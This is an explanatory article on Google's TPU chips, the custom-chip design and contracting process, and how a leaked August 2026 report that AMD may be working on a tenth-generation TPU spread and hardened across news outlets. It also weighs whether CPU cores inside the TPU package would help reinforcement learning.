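# AMD as a designer of custom AI chips for Google

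## TPUs, and how custom AI chips get designed

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an AI chip that Google designs for its own data centres and now also supplies to other companies. Google decides what the chip should do, then relies on outside chip companies to turn that plan into something a factory can build, and often to manage production. Its current design partners are Broadcom and MediaTek. According to a leaked analyst note from August 2026, Google is also working on the tenth TPU generation with AMD (Advanced Micro Devices), an American company that sells general-purpose processors and its own AI chips. Neither Google nor AMD has confirmed this.

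### What a TPU does

Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights and adds up the results. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. During training, computers adjust the weights until the model performs well. The weights then stay fixed during inference, when the model answers requests.

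An ordinary processor (CPU) can multiply matrices, but it spends most of its energy fetching numbers and controlling the operation. In a 2025 lecture, *Architectures for the AI Era*, Norman Jouppi, one of the TPU's architects, said that adding two 8-bit numbers took 0.03 picojoules on an older manufacturing process, a tiny fraction of the energy used for those other steps. Google's solution was the systolic array, a 1970s idea that uses a grid of simple cells that can only multiply and add. The chip loads the weights into the cells in advance. Input numbers then enter at one edge and move across the grid, one cell per clock tick, and each cell multiplies the passing number by its weight and adds the product to a running sum. The chip therefore reads a number from memory once and uses it many times, more than 100 according to Jouppi.

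The first TPU had 65,536 cells in a 256 by 256 grid. Each cell performed one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, and the clock ticked 700 million times a second, giving a peak of about 92 trillion operations a second. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reported that control circuits took up just 2% of the chip. The TPU received its instructions from the server's general-purpose processor, the host CPU, instead of fetching them itself.

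A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a programmable processor that its maker sells to many customers. Nvidia is the largest supplier, and AMD sells a competing data-centre line called Instinct. GPUs began as graphics chips and proved good at AI because they perform thousands of calculations in parallel. They also have to run scientific simulations and other customer workloads, so they devote more of their area to scheduling and control than TPUs do. The two have become more alike technically since 2015, as GPUs have gained matrix units and TPUs have gained programmable parts. But Nvidia and AMD still design for a whole market, whereas Google can drop any feature that its own models do not need.

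That makes the TPU a custom AI chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit). The American chip company Marvell says in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with US regulators, that a custom product follows a single customer's requirements, while a standard product goes to several buyers in identical form.

### Why Google and others design their own

Google's engineers had discussed specialised chips since 2006 but had concluded that the few programs able to use them could run at almost no cost on spare capacity. They changed their minds in 2013, according to Jouppi and colleagues, when a projection showed that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and had it designed and running in its data centres within 15 months.

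On six of Google's internal applications, the first TPU ran about 15 to 30 times faster than an Nvidia K80 GPU or an Intel server CPU of the period. Google's own engineers made the comparison, and they ran the GPU below its top clock speed because of power and cooling limits in their servers. The result is good evidence that a specialized chip could beat a general-purpose one in 2015, but it is little guide to today, when Nvidia's and AMD's chips each have more raw speed than Google's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy*, Google's current training chip reaches 12.6 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) in a 4-bit number format, against 35 for Nvidia's Rubin in training and 40 for AMD's MI455X.

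The case for custom chips now rests mostly on cost. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that the seventh-generation TPU costs Google about 44% less to own and run than a comparable Nvidia GB200 system, with roughly 10% less peak computing power and memory bandwidth. These figures come from the firm's own cost model, since neither Google nor Nvidia publishes the inputs. The estimated cost is lower because the margin Google pays Broadcom on each TPU is smaller than the one Nvidia earns on its GPUs, and Nvidia also earns its margin on the CPUs, switches and cables around the GPU.

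Designing a custom chip has a large fixed cost, so it makes sense only for buyers who need a huge number of them. Suppose a design costs $500 million. That adds $500 to the cost of each chip if the buyer orders a million, but $50,000 if it orders 10,000, in which case it would do better with GPUs. This is why hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, dominate the field. Amazon started its own chip programme in 2013, the same year as Google.

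Control is another reason to use custom chips. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that AI companies want to control their own destiny (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He has also argued that custom hardware can build in functions that a GPU has to perform in software, according to The National CIO Review's *Broadcom Details AI Backlog Growth and System-Level AI Delivery*. Tan sells custom chips, so he has an interest in promoting them. Google has not given up GPUs. *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon* (Burke, 2026) noted that Google Cloud would be among the first to offer Nvidia's Rubin systems, partly because many customers have built their software on Nvidia's tools.

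### The TPU from 2015 to 2026

The first TPU handled inference only, and Google kept buying GPUs for training. In four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues tested, the TPU's memory was too slow to keep its matrix unit supplied with data. They calculated that the K80's faster memory would have tripled the TPU's actual output. From the second generation on, Google used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Samsung and SK Hynix supplied it, according to SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy*.

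With the second generation, Google also began connecting TPUs directly to one another so that hundreds, and later thousands, could train one model together. Google calls such a group a pod.

| Generation | Year | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2015 | Inference only, on a card that fits existing servers |
| v2 | 2017 | Training; HBM; 256 chips in one network |
| v3 | 2018 | Second matrix unit in each core; water cooling; four times as many chips per pod |
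| v4 | 2021 | Optical switches that regroup racks for each job |
| v5 | 2023 | Pods of up to 8,960 chips |
| v6 (Trillium) | 2024 | Matrix units with four times as many cells |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | Two compute chiplets in one package; pods of up to 9,216 chips |
| v8 | 2026 | Separate chips for training (8t) and inference (8i) |

Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, wrote that the company had foreseen rising demand for inference several years earlier and had decided that training and inference should each have a specialised chip. Each chip can also do the other's job, but less efficiently.

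The two chips differ because training and inference make different demands on hardware. Training keeps the arithmetic units busy for weeks, so the 8t has the higher peak computing power and works in pods of 9,600 chips. When a model answers a user, it produces text piece by piece, and memory limits the speed because the chip has to read the weights and a stored record of the conversation for each piece. The 8i therefore has 384 megabytes of memory on the chip itself, three times as much as the 8t, and 288 gigabytes of HBM against 216 (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). Google also recommends the 8i for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model acts, receives a score and changes in the direction of higher scores. This training includes a great deal of inference because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored.

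The two chips also use different networks. The 8t keeps the older three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each row of chips closes into a ring. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message may have to travel halfway around one ring in each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. The 8i's network, Boardfly, cuts the longest trip among 1,024 chips to seven steps. This helps when a chip may need data from any other chip before it can continue.

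*Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*, from Tom's Hardware, describes two systems that Google added in November 2026. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package. The 8tx reuses the 8t's silicon for confidential computing and replaces Google's own Axion host CPU with an AMD EPYC processor. AMD is thus already a confirmed supplier of the host CPU for a TPU server, though not of any part of the TPU itself. According to Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, some of which install the chips in their own data centres. In November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon".

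A TPU generation is a family of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom worked on the TPU 8t and MediaTek on the TPU 8i, so a company can contribute to a generation by working on just one of its chips.

### From specification to finished chip

The first step is the architecture, which the customer designs. Google's architects choose the size of the matrix units, the amount of memory, the number formats and the network, working with the people who write the models and the compiler, the software that translates a model into chip instructions. In the 8i, for example, Google sized the on-chip memory to fit the conversation records of reasoning models. The architects have to guess what models will look like when the chip reaches data centres years later, and they have to leave things out. The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google’s TPU Design Team* reports that joint work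 across teams led to hardware that was simpler to design and easier for software to control. Jouppi recalled that the rule for the second TPU was to invent only what was necessary. The team started from a familiar type of processor because compilers for it already existed.

The next stage is logic design. Engineers describe the chip's behaviour register by register in a specialised programming language, then run simulations to find errors before the chip is made. The customer usually writes the parts that make its chip distinctive, such as the matrix unit, and the partner often contributes the surrounding parts. It is hard for outsiders to tell exactly how the work is divided. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2023 that Google had mainly designed the TPUs itself, with varying help from Broadcom in the middle and later stages. Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm, calls Broadcom a co-developer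 of the core architecture. The two descriptions may refer to different TPU generations.

Chip designers also avoid designing many parts from scratch by using IP (intellectual property) blocks, which are ready-made pieces of chip design that one company licenses or supplies to another. Some blocks connect the processor to its HBM, and others are CPU cores or security circuits. One of the hardest to design is the SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), which turns wide streams of data into very fast signals on a few wires and back again. The second TPU already had 64 SerDes links, each carrying 40 gigabits a second. These circuits handle analogue signals, so engineers must redesign and retest them for every new manufacturing process.

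Customers hire a design partner in large part because it normally provides these blocks. Broadcom's fiscal 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) describes a platform that combines a customer's logic with HBM, SerDes, processor cores and advanced packaging. Marvell offers similar components, plus optical links and custom versions of HBM.

The next step is physical layout, most of which the partner does. Engineers use software to convert the logic into billions of transistors, position each one, route the wires between them, and check that signals arrive on time and the chip doesn't overheat. Layout can affect what a chip can do. When Google made the third TPU, most of the team was still busy with the second, so the logic could change only a little. According to Jouppi, a tighter layout made room for a second matrix unit in each core.

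The partner then sends the final design files to the factory, a step called tape-out. From these files the factory makes masks, the patterned plates used to project the circuit onto silicon. A mistake found after tape-out can require new masks and months of delay. The one-off cost of engineers, design software, licences, masks and test chips is called non-recurring engineering (NRE). It is the same whether the customer orders ten thousand chips or a million.

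The customer and the partner outsource manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has produced the TPUs and makes the eighth generation on its 3-nanometre process. TSMC prints many copies of the design on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Some copies have defects, and the share that works, called the yield, largely determines the cost of each working chip. The partner usually orders the wafers because it buys for many products at once and already has a place in TSMC's schedule.

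Chiplets are small pieces of silicon that work together like a single chip inside one package, the housing that connects them and the memory to the circuit board. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) identified two compute chiplets, eight stacks of HBM and what looked like separate communication chiplets in a photograph of Ironwood. Chiplets get around the size limit on a single piece of silicon and allow a different company to supply one of the pieces. TSMC does the most advanced packaging, and the partner coordinates the work.

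The last steps are testing the chips and supplying them in volume. Specialist contractors do much of the testing; Broadcom names ASE and Amkor among those that assemble and test its products. The partner forecasts demand, reserves capacity, replaces faulty parts and ships finished chips to the customer, which installs them in its own boards and racks.

### Three kinds of contract

A company can work on a TPU without doing all of this. AMD might do everything after the architecture, supply one piece of the package, or hand over a design and leave the rest to others. Chip companies keep their contracts confidential, so the table gives the usual terms, not those of any known agreement between Google and AMD.

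| | Full design partner | Chiplet supplier | IP licensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the engineering | The customer, through one-off fees; the partner covers any shortfall | The supplier for its standard design; the customer for changes | The licensor for the original block; the customer for fitting it into the chip |
| Who buys the wafers | The partner | The supplier, for its own chiplet only | The customer or its design partner |
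| Who carries the risk | The partner for yield and delivery; both sides if demand falls | The supplier, for its own chiplet | Mostly the customer |
| What the partner earns on | Each finished chip, plus engineering fees | Each chiplet | A licence fee, often with a royalty per chip |

A **full design partner** provides IP blocks, does the layout, manages production and sells the finished chips to the customer. Google buys TPUs from Broadcom this way. This arrangement brings in the most revenue, because the price of each chip includes the silicon, the packaging and often the HBM, but not the highest gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product). If a partner buys memory for $3,000 and resells it for $3,000, its revenue rises but its profit stays the same, so its gross margin falls.

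The full design partner also takes the most financial risk. A custom chip has only one possible buyer, so if that buyer cancels orders, the partner can be left with stock it cannot sell. One-off fees only partly protect it. Marvell warns investors that customers may refuse to pay engineering costs, pay less than the work costs, or fail to pay what they agreed. Broadcom says that it often spends heavily to win a project without knowing whether it will succeed, and that some contracts require it to compensate customers if another company sues over patents.

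A **chiplet supplier** designs and sells one piece of the package, such as a chiplet with CPU cores. It orders wafers only for that piece, and Google or a full design partner combines it with the compute chiplets and the memory. The supplier's revenue per TPU is much smaller than a full design partner's, but it can reuse a chiplet it already makes for its own products, which keeps the extra engineering low. However, the chiplet needs a connection that matches those of the neighbouring chiplets, and the supplier has to test every piece before delivery, because one bad chiplet can ruin a package full of expensive memory. The contract has to specify who pays when that happens.

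An **IP licensor** delivers the design for a block of a chip, but no silicon. The British company Arm mainly works this way, and Google's Axion CPUs use its technology. The customer or its design partner places the block in the chip, adapts it to the manufacturing process and orders the wafers. The licensor has almost no production risk or direct costs, so nearly all of its small revenue counts as gross margin. However, it loses control because the customer learns a good deal about how the block works, and it earns nothing from the surrounding memory, packaging or assembly.

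Contracts can mix these terms. A chiplet supplier may charge a one-off fee for changes, and a licensor may send engineers to help with the layout. A customer may also buy the memory, or even the wafers, directly, in which case the design partner does the same engineering but reports far lower sales.

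## What was reported in August 2026

The public evidence that AMD is working on a TPU consists of four sentences from the leaked part of a SemiAnalysis note to paying clients. An X user known as Sean quoted them on Friday 14 August 2026. Tom's Hardware published an article, *Google reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU*, on Sunday 16 August, and within days news sites in China, Italy and the Gulf had covered the story.

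### What SemiAnalysis wrote

SemiAnalysis opened the passage with "market chatter suggests", referring to talk that Google and AMD are working together on a v10-generation TPU project. The passage does not identify who was talking or how close they were to either company. This is weaker sourcing than standard phrases in financial journalism such as "people familiar with the matter", which at least indicate that a reporter spoke to someone with direct knowledge.

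SemiAnalysis follows the field closely. In a later public post, it said that its paid model tracks Google's TPU shipments by quarter and includes estimates for v9 and v10 chips. A company in that business hears a lot of supply-chain talk and has a reason to filter it, so its decision to pass this item on to clients is some evidence for the claim, though weak, because SemiAnalysis itself called it chatter.

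SemiAnalysis wrote about only one project in the generation, though many readers took the claim more broadly. Broadcom, MediaTek or others could be handling the generation's other chips.

SemiAnalysis wrote that this would be AMD's first real involvement in a custom AI chip, even though the company already has a custom silicon team. It credited AMD with strong IP, "especially in advanced packaging and SoIC", TSMC's method of bonding chiplets directly on top of one another. It suggested that AMD's CPU designs "could also be a draw", because Google and its customers are pushing for TPUs with CPU cores in the same package for reinforcement learning.

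The idea of a TPU with built-in CPU cores was not new. In June 2026, Mujtaba had reported in *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 "Triggerfish"* that Google was working with MediaTek on a ninth-generation chip that would combine a CPU die and a compute die in one package. The June article makes it more believable that Google wants such chips, but it gives less support to the claim about AMD, because it suggests that Google can get them from a partner it already has.

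The four sentences therefore contain claims of quite different strength:

| Claim | How SemiAnalysis put it | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Google and AMD are working on a v10 project | As market chatter | No second source |
| AMD is strong in advanced packaging | As a fact | AMD's existing products |
| Google and its customers want CPU cores in the TPU package | As a fact | Mujtaba's report on the ninth generation |
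| AMD's CPU designs attracted Google | As a possibility | None |

The claim that made the news is the one in the first row.

### How the wording hardened

Tom's Hardware quoted the four sentences in full and wrote "if accurate" before drawing conclusions from them, but it made stronger claims in its headline and first line. It wrote in the headline that Google "reportedly taps AMD to design" the next TPU, and began the article by stating, citing the note, that Google "has teamed up with AMD". "Taps" implies that Google had chosen AMD for the job. SemiAnalysis had not written that, or that AMD would design a whole chip. The verb may just be a habit of the trade press, which had used it for MediaTek in June, but many readers see only the headline.

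Later writers often worked from Tom's Hardware instead of the note, and small changes accumulated. On 17 August the technology site tbreak reprinted the passage and said that nothing was confirmed. It also credited SemiAnalysis with Tom's Hardware's argument about which v10 chips AMD was unlikely to be designing. The same day, 超能网 in China published *谷歌邀请AMD设计下一代TPU* (2026), which means "Google invites AMD to design next-generation TPU". The headline also contains a "may", but it applies to the CPU cores in the package, not the invitation. The Italian site Multiplayer.it was more careful, writing in its headline, *Google potrebbe collaborare con AMD per la TPU di decima generazione*, that Google "could collaborate" with AMD.

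One article also lost a hedge in translation. The Chinese financial news service Zhitong Finance opened its article of 18 August, *传谷歌(GOOGL.US)携手AMD(AMD.US)打造下一代AI芯片 Wedbush直呼“行业或将巨变”*, by citing recent reports that the two companies were working together. The English version, Zhitongcaijing's *Rumor has it that Google (GOOGL.US) will join hands with AMD (AMD.US)* (2026), is apparently a machine translation, since it calls Marvell "Mywell Technology". It says the service "learned recently" that Google is cooperating with AMD, as if the service had found this out itself. Both versions also say SemiAnalysis believes Google will use AMD for the tenth generation, and both add networking to AMD's attractions. Neither point is in the leaked passage. Tom's Hardware had included interconnects in its own list of guesses, which is probably where the networking came from.

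In *Reports: Google partnering with AMD for next-gen hybrid TPU*, published on Network World, Patrizio (2026) wrote that "a number of industry reports" described the project. That phrase links to the Tom's Hardware article and the X post, which are both based on the same note. Patrizio also wrote that the companies were exploring a hybrid chip with CPU cores in the package, but SemiAnalysis had mentioned the CPU cores only as a possible reason for Google's interest.

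On 19 August, IT之家's *传闻谷歌找上 AMD，扩展 TPU v10 合作对象* (2026) gave one of the more accurate accounts, describing its source as a leaked SemiAnalysis report of a market rumour. However, it replaced SoIC, the one specific packaging skill SemiAnalysis had named, with "SoC" (system on a chip), a general term for any chip that combines several functions.

At about the same time, TrendForce's *Marvell, AMD Reportedly Shake Up Google TPU Race* covered the rumour alongside Google's agreement with Marvell from the same week. TrendForce wrote "if confirmed" about AMD in the article, but its headline applied one "reportedly" to both companies. Marvell had issued a press release and given Google a warrant to buy nearly 59 million Marvell shares, whereas no company document supported the AMD story.

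Two months later, the story reappeared in Russia as fact. Открытые системы's *В Google вместе с AMD разрабатывают гибридный ИИ-ускоритель следующего поколения* (2026), published on 18 October, says in its headline that Google is developing a hybrid AI accelerator with AMD. The text closely follows Patrizio's article, even repeating its asides about a Google inference project called Frozen v2 and AMD's partnership with the chip company Cerebras. It cites only "industry reports".

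By then the story was available in four languages, and readers might reasonably have thought that many journalists had confirmed it. But ten articles based on one note add no evidence beyond the note itself. The claim would be much more likely to be true if ten reporters had each confirmed it with a separate source.

### What Tom's Hardware added

Tom's Hardware also inferred that AMD might be working on a third kind of v10 TPU, a hybrid for reinforcement learning and AI agents. It thought AMD was unlikely to be implementing the main training or inference chips, which it calls v10t and v10i, because Google has designed TPUs for many generations, with Broadcom doing the silicon design, and hardly needs AMD for a conventional one. It reasoned that Google must want something a CPU maker can provide, such as CPU designs, programmable logic, interconnects or packaging expertise.

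This guess is sensible and fits what SemiAnalysis wrote about CPU cores, but it is inferred from Google's past needs, which give it only moderate support. Google already had a capable partner in Broadcom when it planned the eighth generation, yet it brought in MediaTek for the TPU 8i, a standard inference chip. A company may add a supplier to get a lower price, more engineers, more manufacturing capacity or a skill it lacks, and any of those motives could lead Google to give AMD an ordinary TPU. The names v10t and v10i are also guesses, based on the 8t and 8i. Google has not announced how it will divide the tenth generation, or whether it will keep separate chips for training and inference.

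### The Wedbush comment

Matt Bryson, an analyst at the American brokerage Wedbush Securities, wrote in a research note quoted by 智通财经 that it would be notable if Google chose AMD over Broadcom, Marvell or Intel. Bryson said Intel had recently been a popular candidate for this kind of work, and that the rumour alone showed the value of chip-design skills and IP blocks. Bryson also thought that, with hardware in short supply, one chipmaker could gain without its rivals losing out.

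Bryson's comment gives no further evidence for the story. Bryson wrote "if", called the story a rumour and cited no sources in the quoted passage. The Chinese headline also made the comment sound more dramatic. It has Wedbush exclaiming that the industry may be in for an upheaval, while the web address of the Seeking Alpha item on the same comment, which Patrizio links to, contains the words "could be significant".

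Bryson's framing of AMD as an alternative to Marvell was out of date by 19 August, when investors were reacting to the agreement between Google and Marvell. Google was adding suppliers, so AMD could become one without displacing another.

### Share prices on 14 August

AMD's shares rose 6.5% and Broadcom's fell 5.9% on the Friday when the SemiAnalysis excerpt began to circulate. In Daily H.E.A.T.'s *the missing sentence*, the head of the investment firm Tuttle Capital Management linked both moves in part to the excerpt, and said many traders read it as news that AMD was taking Google's chip business from Broadcom.

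The excerpt does not support that reading. It contained three separate items:

- SemiAnalysis cut its 2026 estimate for Broadcom-related chips because of trouble increasing output of CoWoS-S, a TSMC packaging method that joins processors to high-bandwidth memory.
- For 2027 it lowered its estimate of TPU output again and assigned more of the packaging capacity to Meta and OpenAI, which are also Broadcom customers.
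- It passed on the chatter about AMD.

SemiAnalysis did not connect the third item to the other two. The dates also make a connection unlikely, because a tenth-generation chip would hardly take production from Broadcom in 2026 or 2027, when Google still has a ninth generation to release. The newsletter's author was considering buying Broadcom shares after their price fell and so had a motive to play down the threat, but anyone who has seen the excerpt can check whether it connects the third item to the others.

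AMD had also priced a $4.75 billion bond offering that week. Broadcom faced worries about a platform through which private lenders finance customers' purchases of its chips, and Bank of America had downgraded Broadcom's credit on Monday. 李 attributes Friday's fall to those worries in *AI融资担忧发酵，博通盘中重挫7%，3700亿潜在风险响警钟*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Broadcom's shares were already lower when the market opened that day, and Sean's post went up at about 1:06 p.m. New York time, according to the timestamp X encodes in the post's identifier. The post therefore cannot have started the fall, although SemiAnalysis's clients may have had the note earlier.

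AMD's shares were down more than 3% before the market opened on Tuesday. They fell 3.7% on Wednesday, which StockStory's *AMD and Intel Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026) attributed to the Marvell agreement. None of these movements is useful evidence about the project. Even a rise caused entirely by the leak would show only that traders believed the rumour, based on the same four sentences everyone else had read.

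### What is confirmed and what is unknown

On 17 August, tbreak reported that neither Google nor AMD had commented. AMD has confirmed on its newsroom site that it supplies host CPUs for the TPU 8tx. This does not confirm the August rumour, which concerns a chip two generations later.

If the rumour is true, most of what would determine its importance is still unknown:

- Google and AMD may or may not have a contract. "Working with" could describe early talks or a feasibility study as easily as a signed order, and customers can drop a custom chip before it reaches production.
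- AMD's role could be that of a full design partner, a chiplet supplier or an IP licensor. SemiAnalysis named packaging and CPU technology as the attractions, and AMD could provide them under any of these arrangements. Google also has its own Axion CPUs, so it is not obvious what it would want from AMD's.
- The chip has no public name. Nothing comparable to "Triggerfish" has emerged for it, and it could be a training chip, an inference chip or a hybrid.
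- AMD's work might replace some of what Broadcom, MediaTek or Marvell would otherwise do, or it might come on top of it.
- Neither the number of chips nor the price is public, so any revenue figure has to start from assumptions.
- There is no date. Google has brought out one TPU generation a year since 2023, and at that pace the tenth would arrive in 2028. Design work on such a chip could well be under way in 2026, which makes the timing of the rumour plausible.

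## Why Google might want CPU cores inside a TPU

According to the SemiAnalysis note, Google and its customers want CPU cores in the TPU package for reinforcement learning. CPUs carry out most of the actions a model tries during this training, and the TPU may sit idle while it waits. Moving the CPUs closer would help only if the distance between the chips causes much of the wait.

### One training step

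Suppose a model is learning to fix bugs in software. A typical step looks like this:

1. The model reads a bug report and writes a change to the program. This is inference, so it runs on the accelerator (a TPU or GPU).
2. The accelerator hands the text to its host CPU, which is in a separate package in the same server.
3. The host CPU sends the text over the data-centre network to another server. CPUs there apply the change, compile the program and run its tests.
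4. The results travel back the same way. The model may read an error message and try again, so everything up to this point can repeat dozens of times.
5. A program on a CPU turns the final result into a score, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.
6. Accelerators use the scores from many attempts to adjust the model's weights, then send the new weights to the accelerators that will generate the next attempts.

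Data crosses between packages when it goes from the accelerator to the host CPU, from there to the other server, and back. The new weights also cross from one accelerator to another. CPU cores inside the TPU package would remove the trip to the host CPU. They would remove the trip across the network only if the tests also ran on those cores, and they would not affect the transfer of weights.

Reinforcement learning can require a great deal of CPU work. In *CPUs are Back*, Wong and Patel (2026) say this work includes compiling and checking code, using tools and running physics simulations. They cite Microsoft's Fairwater data centres for OpenAI, where a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster, or about one watt for every six. They estimate that supporting the cluster takes tens of thousands of CPUs.

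### Delay, bandwidth and power

The TPU 8t connects to its host CPU through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a processor and add-on hardware. The connection is fifth-generation PCIe with 16 lanes, according to a ServeTheHome report cited in TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Such a link carries about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction.

A shared package would reduce the **delay** when the CPU cores and the TPU exchange data. A signal between two packages has to cross several centimetres of circuit board, and the circuits at each end have to encode, decode and check it. Chiplets in one package are millimetres apart and can use simpler circuits. However, the software that manages a transfer often adds more delay than the wires do, and Google would have to redesign that software to get the full benefit.

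Extra bandwidth would barely speed up the transfer of text between a model and its tools. A thousand words take up about 6 kilobytes, which a PCIe link running at 64 gigabytes per second can carry in less than a tenth of a microsecond. Bandwidth matters more when the TPU runs short of memory and has to store the record of a long conversation in the CPU's memory. Moving a 10-gigabyte record takes about 156 milliseconds over the PCIe link, but only 8 milliseconds over a link 20 times as fast.

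A shared package saves a useful amount of power only if Google wants a much faster connection than it has now. Suppose that sending one bit takes 5 picojoules between packages and 0.5 picojoules within one (both numbers are invented). At 64 gigabytes a second, the link would use 2.6 watts between packages and 0.26 watts within one, a trivial difference for a chip that draws perhaps 1,000 watts. At 20 times that speed, it would use 51 watts between packages and 5 watts within one.

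### A worked example

If the accelerator and the CPU take turns, one exchange takes the sum of the accelerator time, the CPU time and the transfer time. The table compares two cases. All the numbers are invented, and the times are in milliseconds.

| | Slow exchange | Rapid exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator time | 40 | 0.2 |
| CPU time | 55 | 0.1 |
| Transfer time, separate packages | 5 | 0.1 |
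| **Total, separate packages** | **100** | **0.4** |
| Transfer time, shared package | 1 | 0.01 |
| **Total, shared package** | **96** | **0.31** |
| Speed-up from the shared package | 1.04 times | 1.29 times |
| Speed-up from halving the CPU time instead | 1.38 times | 1.14 times |

The gain depends on how often the two sides exchange data. In the slow case, they do so ten times a second, and transfers take up only 5% of the time. Even an instant transfer would make the step only 1.05 times faster, so Google would do far better to buy faster CPUs or more of them. In the rapid case, they exchange data 2,500 times a second and transfers take up a quarter of the time, so the shared package is the better choice.

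A large language model that writes code is much closer to the slow case. It usually takes more than 0.2 milliseconds to produce a word, and compiling a program and running its tests can take seconds or minutes. The rapid case better describes a small model that plays a video game or controls a simulated robot. It may also describe some of the host CPU's work, because the software that serves a model to many users often has to decide whose request to process next before each new piece of text.

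The calculation also assumes that the accelerator is idle while the CPU works. In practice, engineers run many attempts at once, so the accelerator can work on one while another waits for its test results. With enough attempts under way in the slow case, the CPUs would limit the speed of training, and shortening the transfer would not make it faster.

Google already sells software for this problem. *Google*, an article by La Rocco on the German site ComputerBase, describes a tool called Agent Compute Engine, which pauses AI agents that are waiting for a tool, a database or a person and moves their data off the accelerator within milliseconds. A second tool, TPU Sync, moves data between the TPU's memory, the host's memory and the network, and distributes new weights during reinforcement learning. Google claims that TPU Sync cuts the delay in moving conversation records by more than 90%. Such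 software works well when an agent waits several seconds, but it cannot help with a wait of a fifth of a millisecond, because moving the data would take longer than the wait. The speed argument for CPU cores in the package is therefore strongest for very frequent, very short exchanges.

### The host CPUs Google uses now

Google uses its own Axion CPU, which has Arm Neoverse V2 cores, as the host processor for both the TPU 8t and the TPU 8i, according to All About Circuits. Arm's instruction set competes with x86, which Intel's and AMD's processors use, and software compiled for one does not run directly on the other.

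The two main eighth-generation TPU systems both use Axion as their host, according to Gupta and Mugazambi, who work at Google. Patrizio's Network World article on the AMD rumour described TPU hosts as x86 processors, which was true of earlier generations but is out of date for these two systems. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the switch to Axion as a move both from x86 to Arm and to Google's own hardware.

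Google also increased the number of CPUs per TPU with the 8i. Wong and Patel count one x86 CPU for every four seventh-generation TPUs, while ServeTheHome reports one Axion for every two TPU 8i chips. This agrees with Vahdat's statement in the April announcement that Google had doubled the number of CPU hosts in each 8i server. The table compares these ratios with Wong and Patel's figures for other companies.

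| Accelerator | Host CPU | Instruction set | Accelerators per CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 | Intel or AMD | x86 | 4 |
| Google TPU 8t | Google Axion | Arm | Not given |
| Google TPU 8i | Google Axion | Arm | 2 |
| Google TPU 8tx | AMD EPYC | x86 | Not given |
| Nvidia Rubin | Nvidia Vera | Arm | 2 |
| AMD MI455X | AMD EPYC "Venice" | x86 | 4 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Amazon Graviton5 | Arm | 4 |

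The ratios are only a rough guide to computing power, because one CPU may have several times as many cores as another. They also leave out the separate CPU servers that run tests and simulations.

Reinforcement learning has a growing need for CPUs, and in 2026 Google met it by putting more of them on the circuit board of the 8i, the TPU that Google Cloud recommends for this work.

Gupta and Mugazambi wrote that Axion had removed the bottleneck that arose when hosts prepared data too slowly. They also described two features of the 8t that bypass the host, one by moving data directly between the TPU's memory and the network cards, and the other by moving it directly between that memory and storage. If the manufacturer's claims about its own product are right, Google has little reason to put CPU cores in the package just to load training data. Neither feature speeds up the separate job of running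 tools and simulations.

### The case for separate CPUs

The main advantage of separate CPUs is flexibility. Training a model on existing text needs few CPUs per accelerator, while reinforcement learning on software projects needs many. Google can assign more CPUs to one job and fewer to another if they are in separate servers. Putting CPU cores in the package means its architects have to choose one number for every chip, years before the chip is in use.

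Suppose Google put 16 CPU cores in each TPU. A job that needed 64 cores per TPU would still have to send three quarters of its CPU work over the network. A job that needed only four would leave 12 idle, so across 100,000 TPUs Google would have paid for 1.2 million idle cores.

The right number is also hard to predict because demand for CPUs is rising. Wong and Patel expect future GPU clusters to use more than Fairwater's one watt in six for CPUs, since accelerators are becoming more efficient much faster than CPUs are. *AMD's CTO on why agentic AI needs more CPUs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, cited a figure of roughly four times as much CPU work for today's AI agents. Papermaster explained that a real task often involves many agents, which start further agents for particular skills and share a growing amount of context, and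 that CPUs coordinate all this. AMD sells CPUs and benefits from this view, and the baseline for the figure is unclear. But Google's decision to double the hosts for the 8i also suggests that demand for CPUs is rising.

Rising demand for CPUs could support either design. It makes CPUs more important to a TPU's performance, which might justify moving some of them closer, but it also makes a CPU core count chosen in 2026 more likely to be wrong by 2028.

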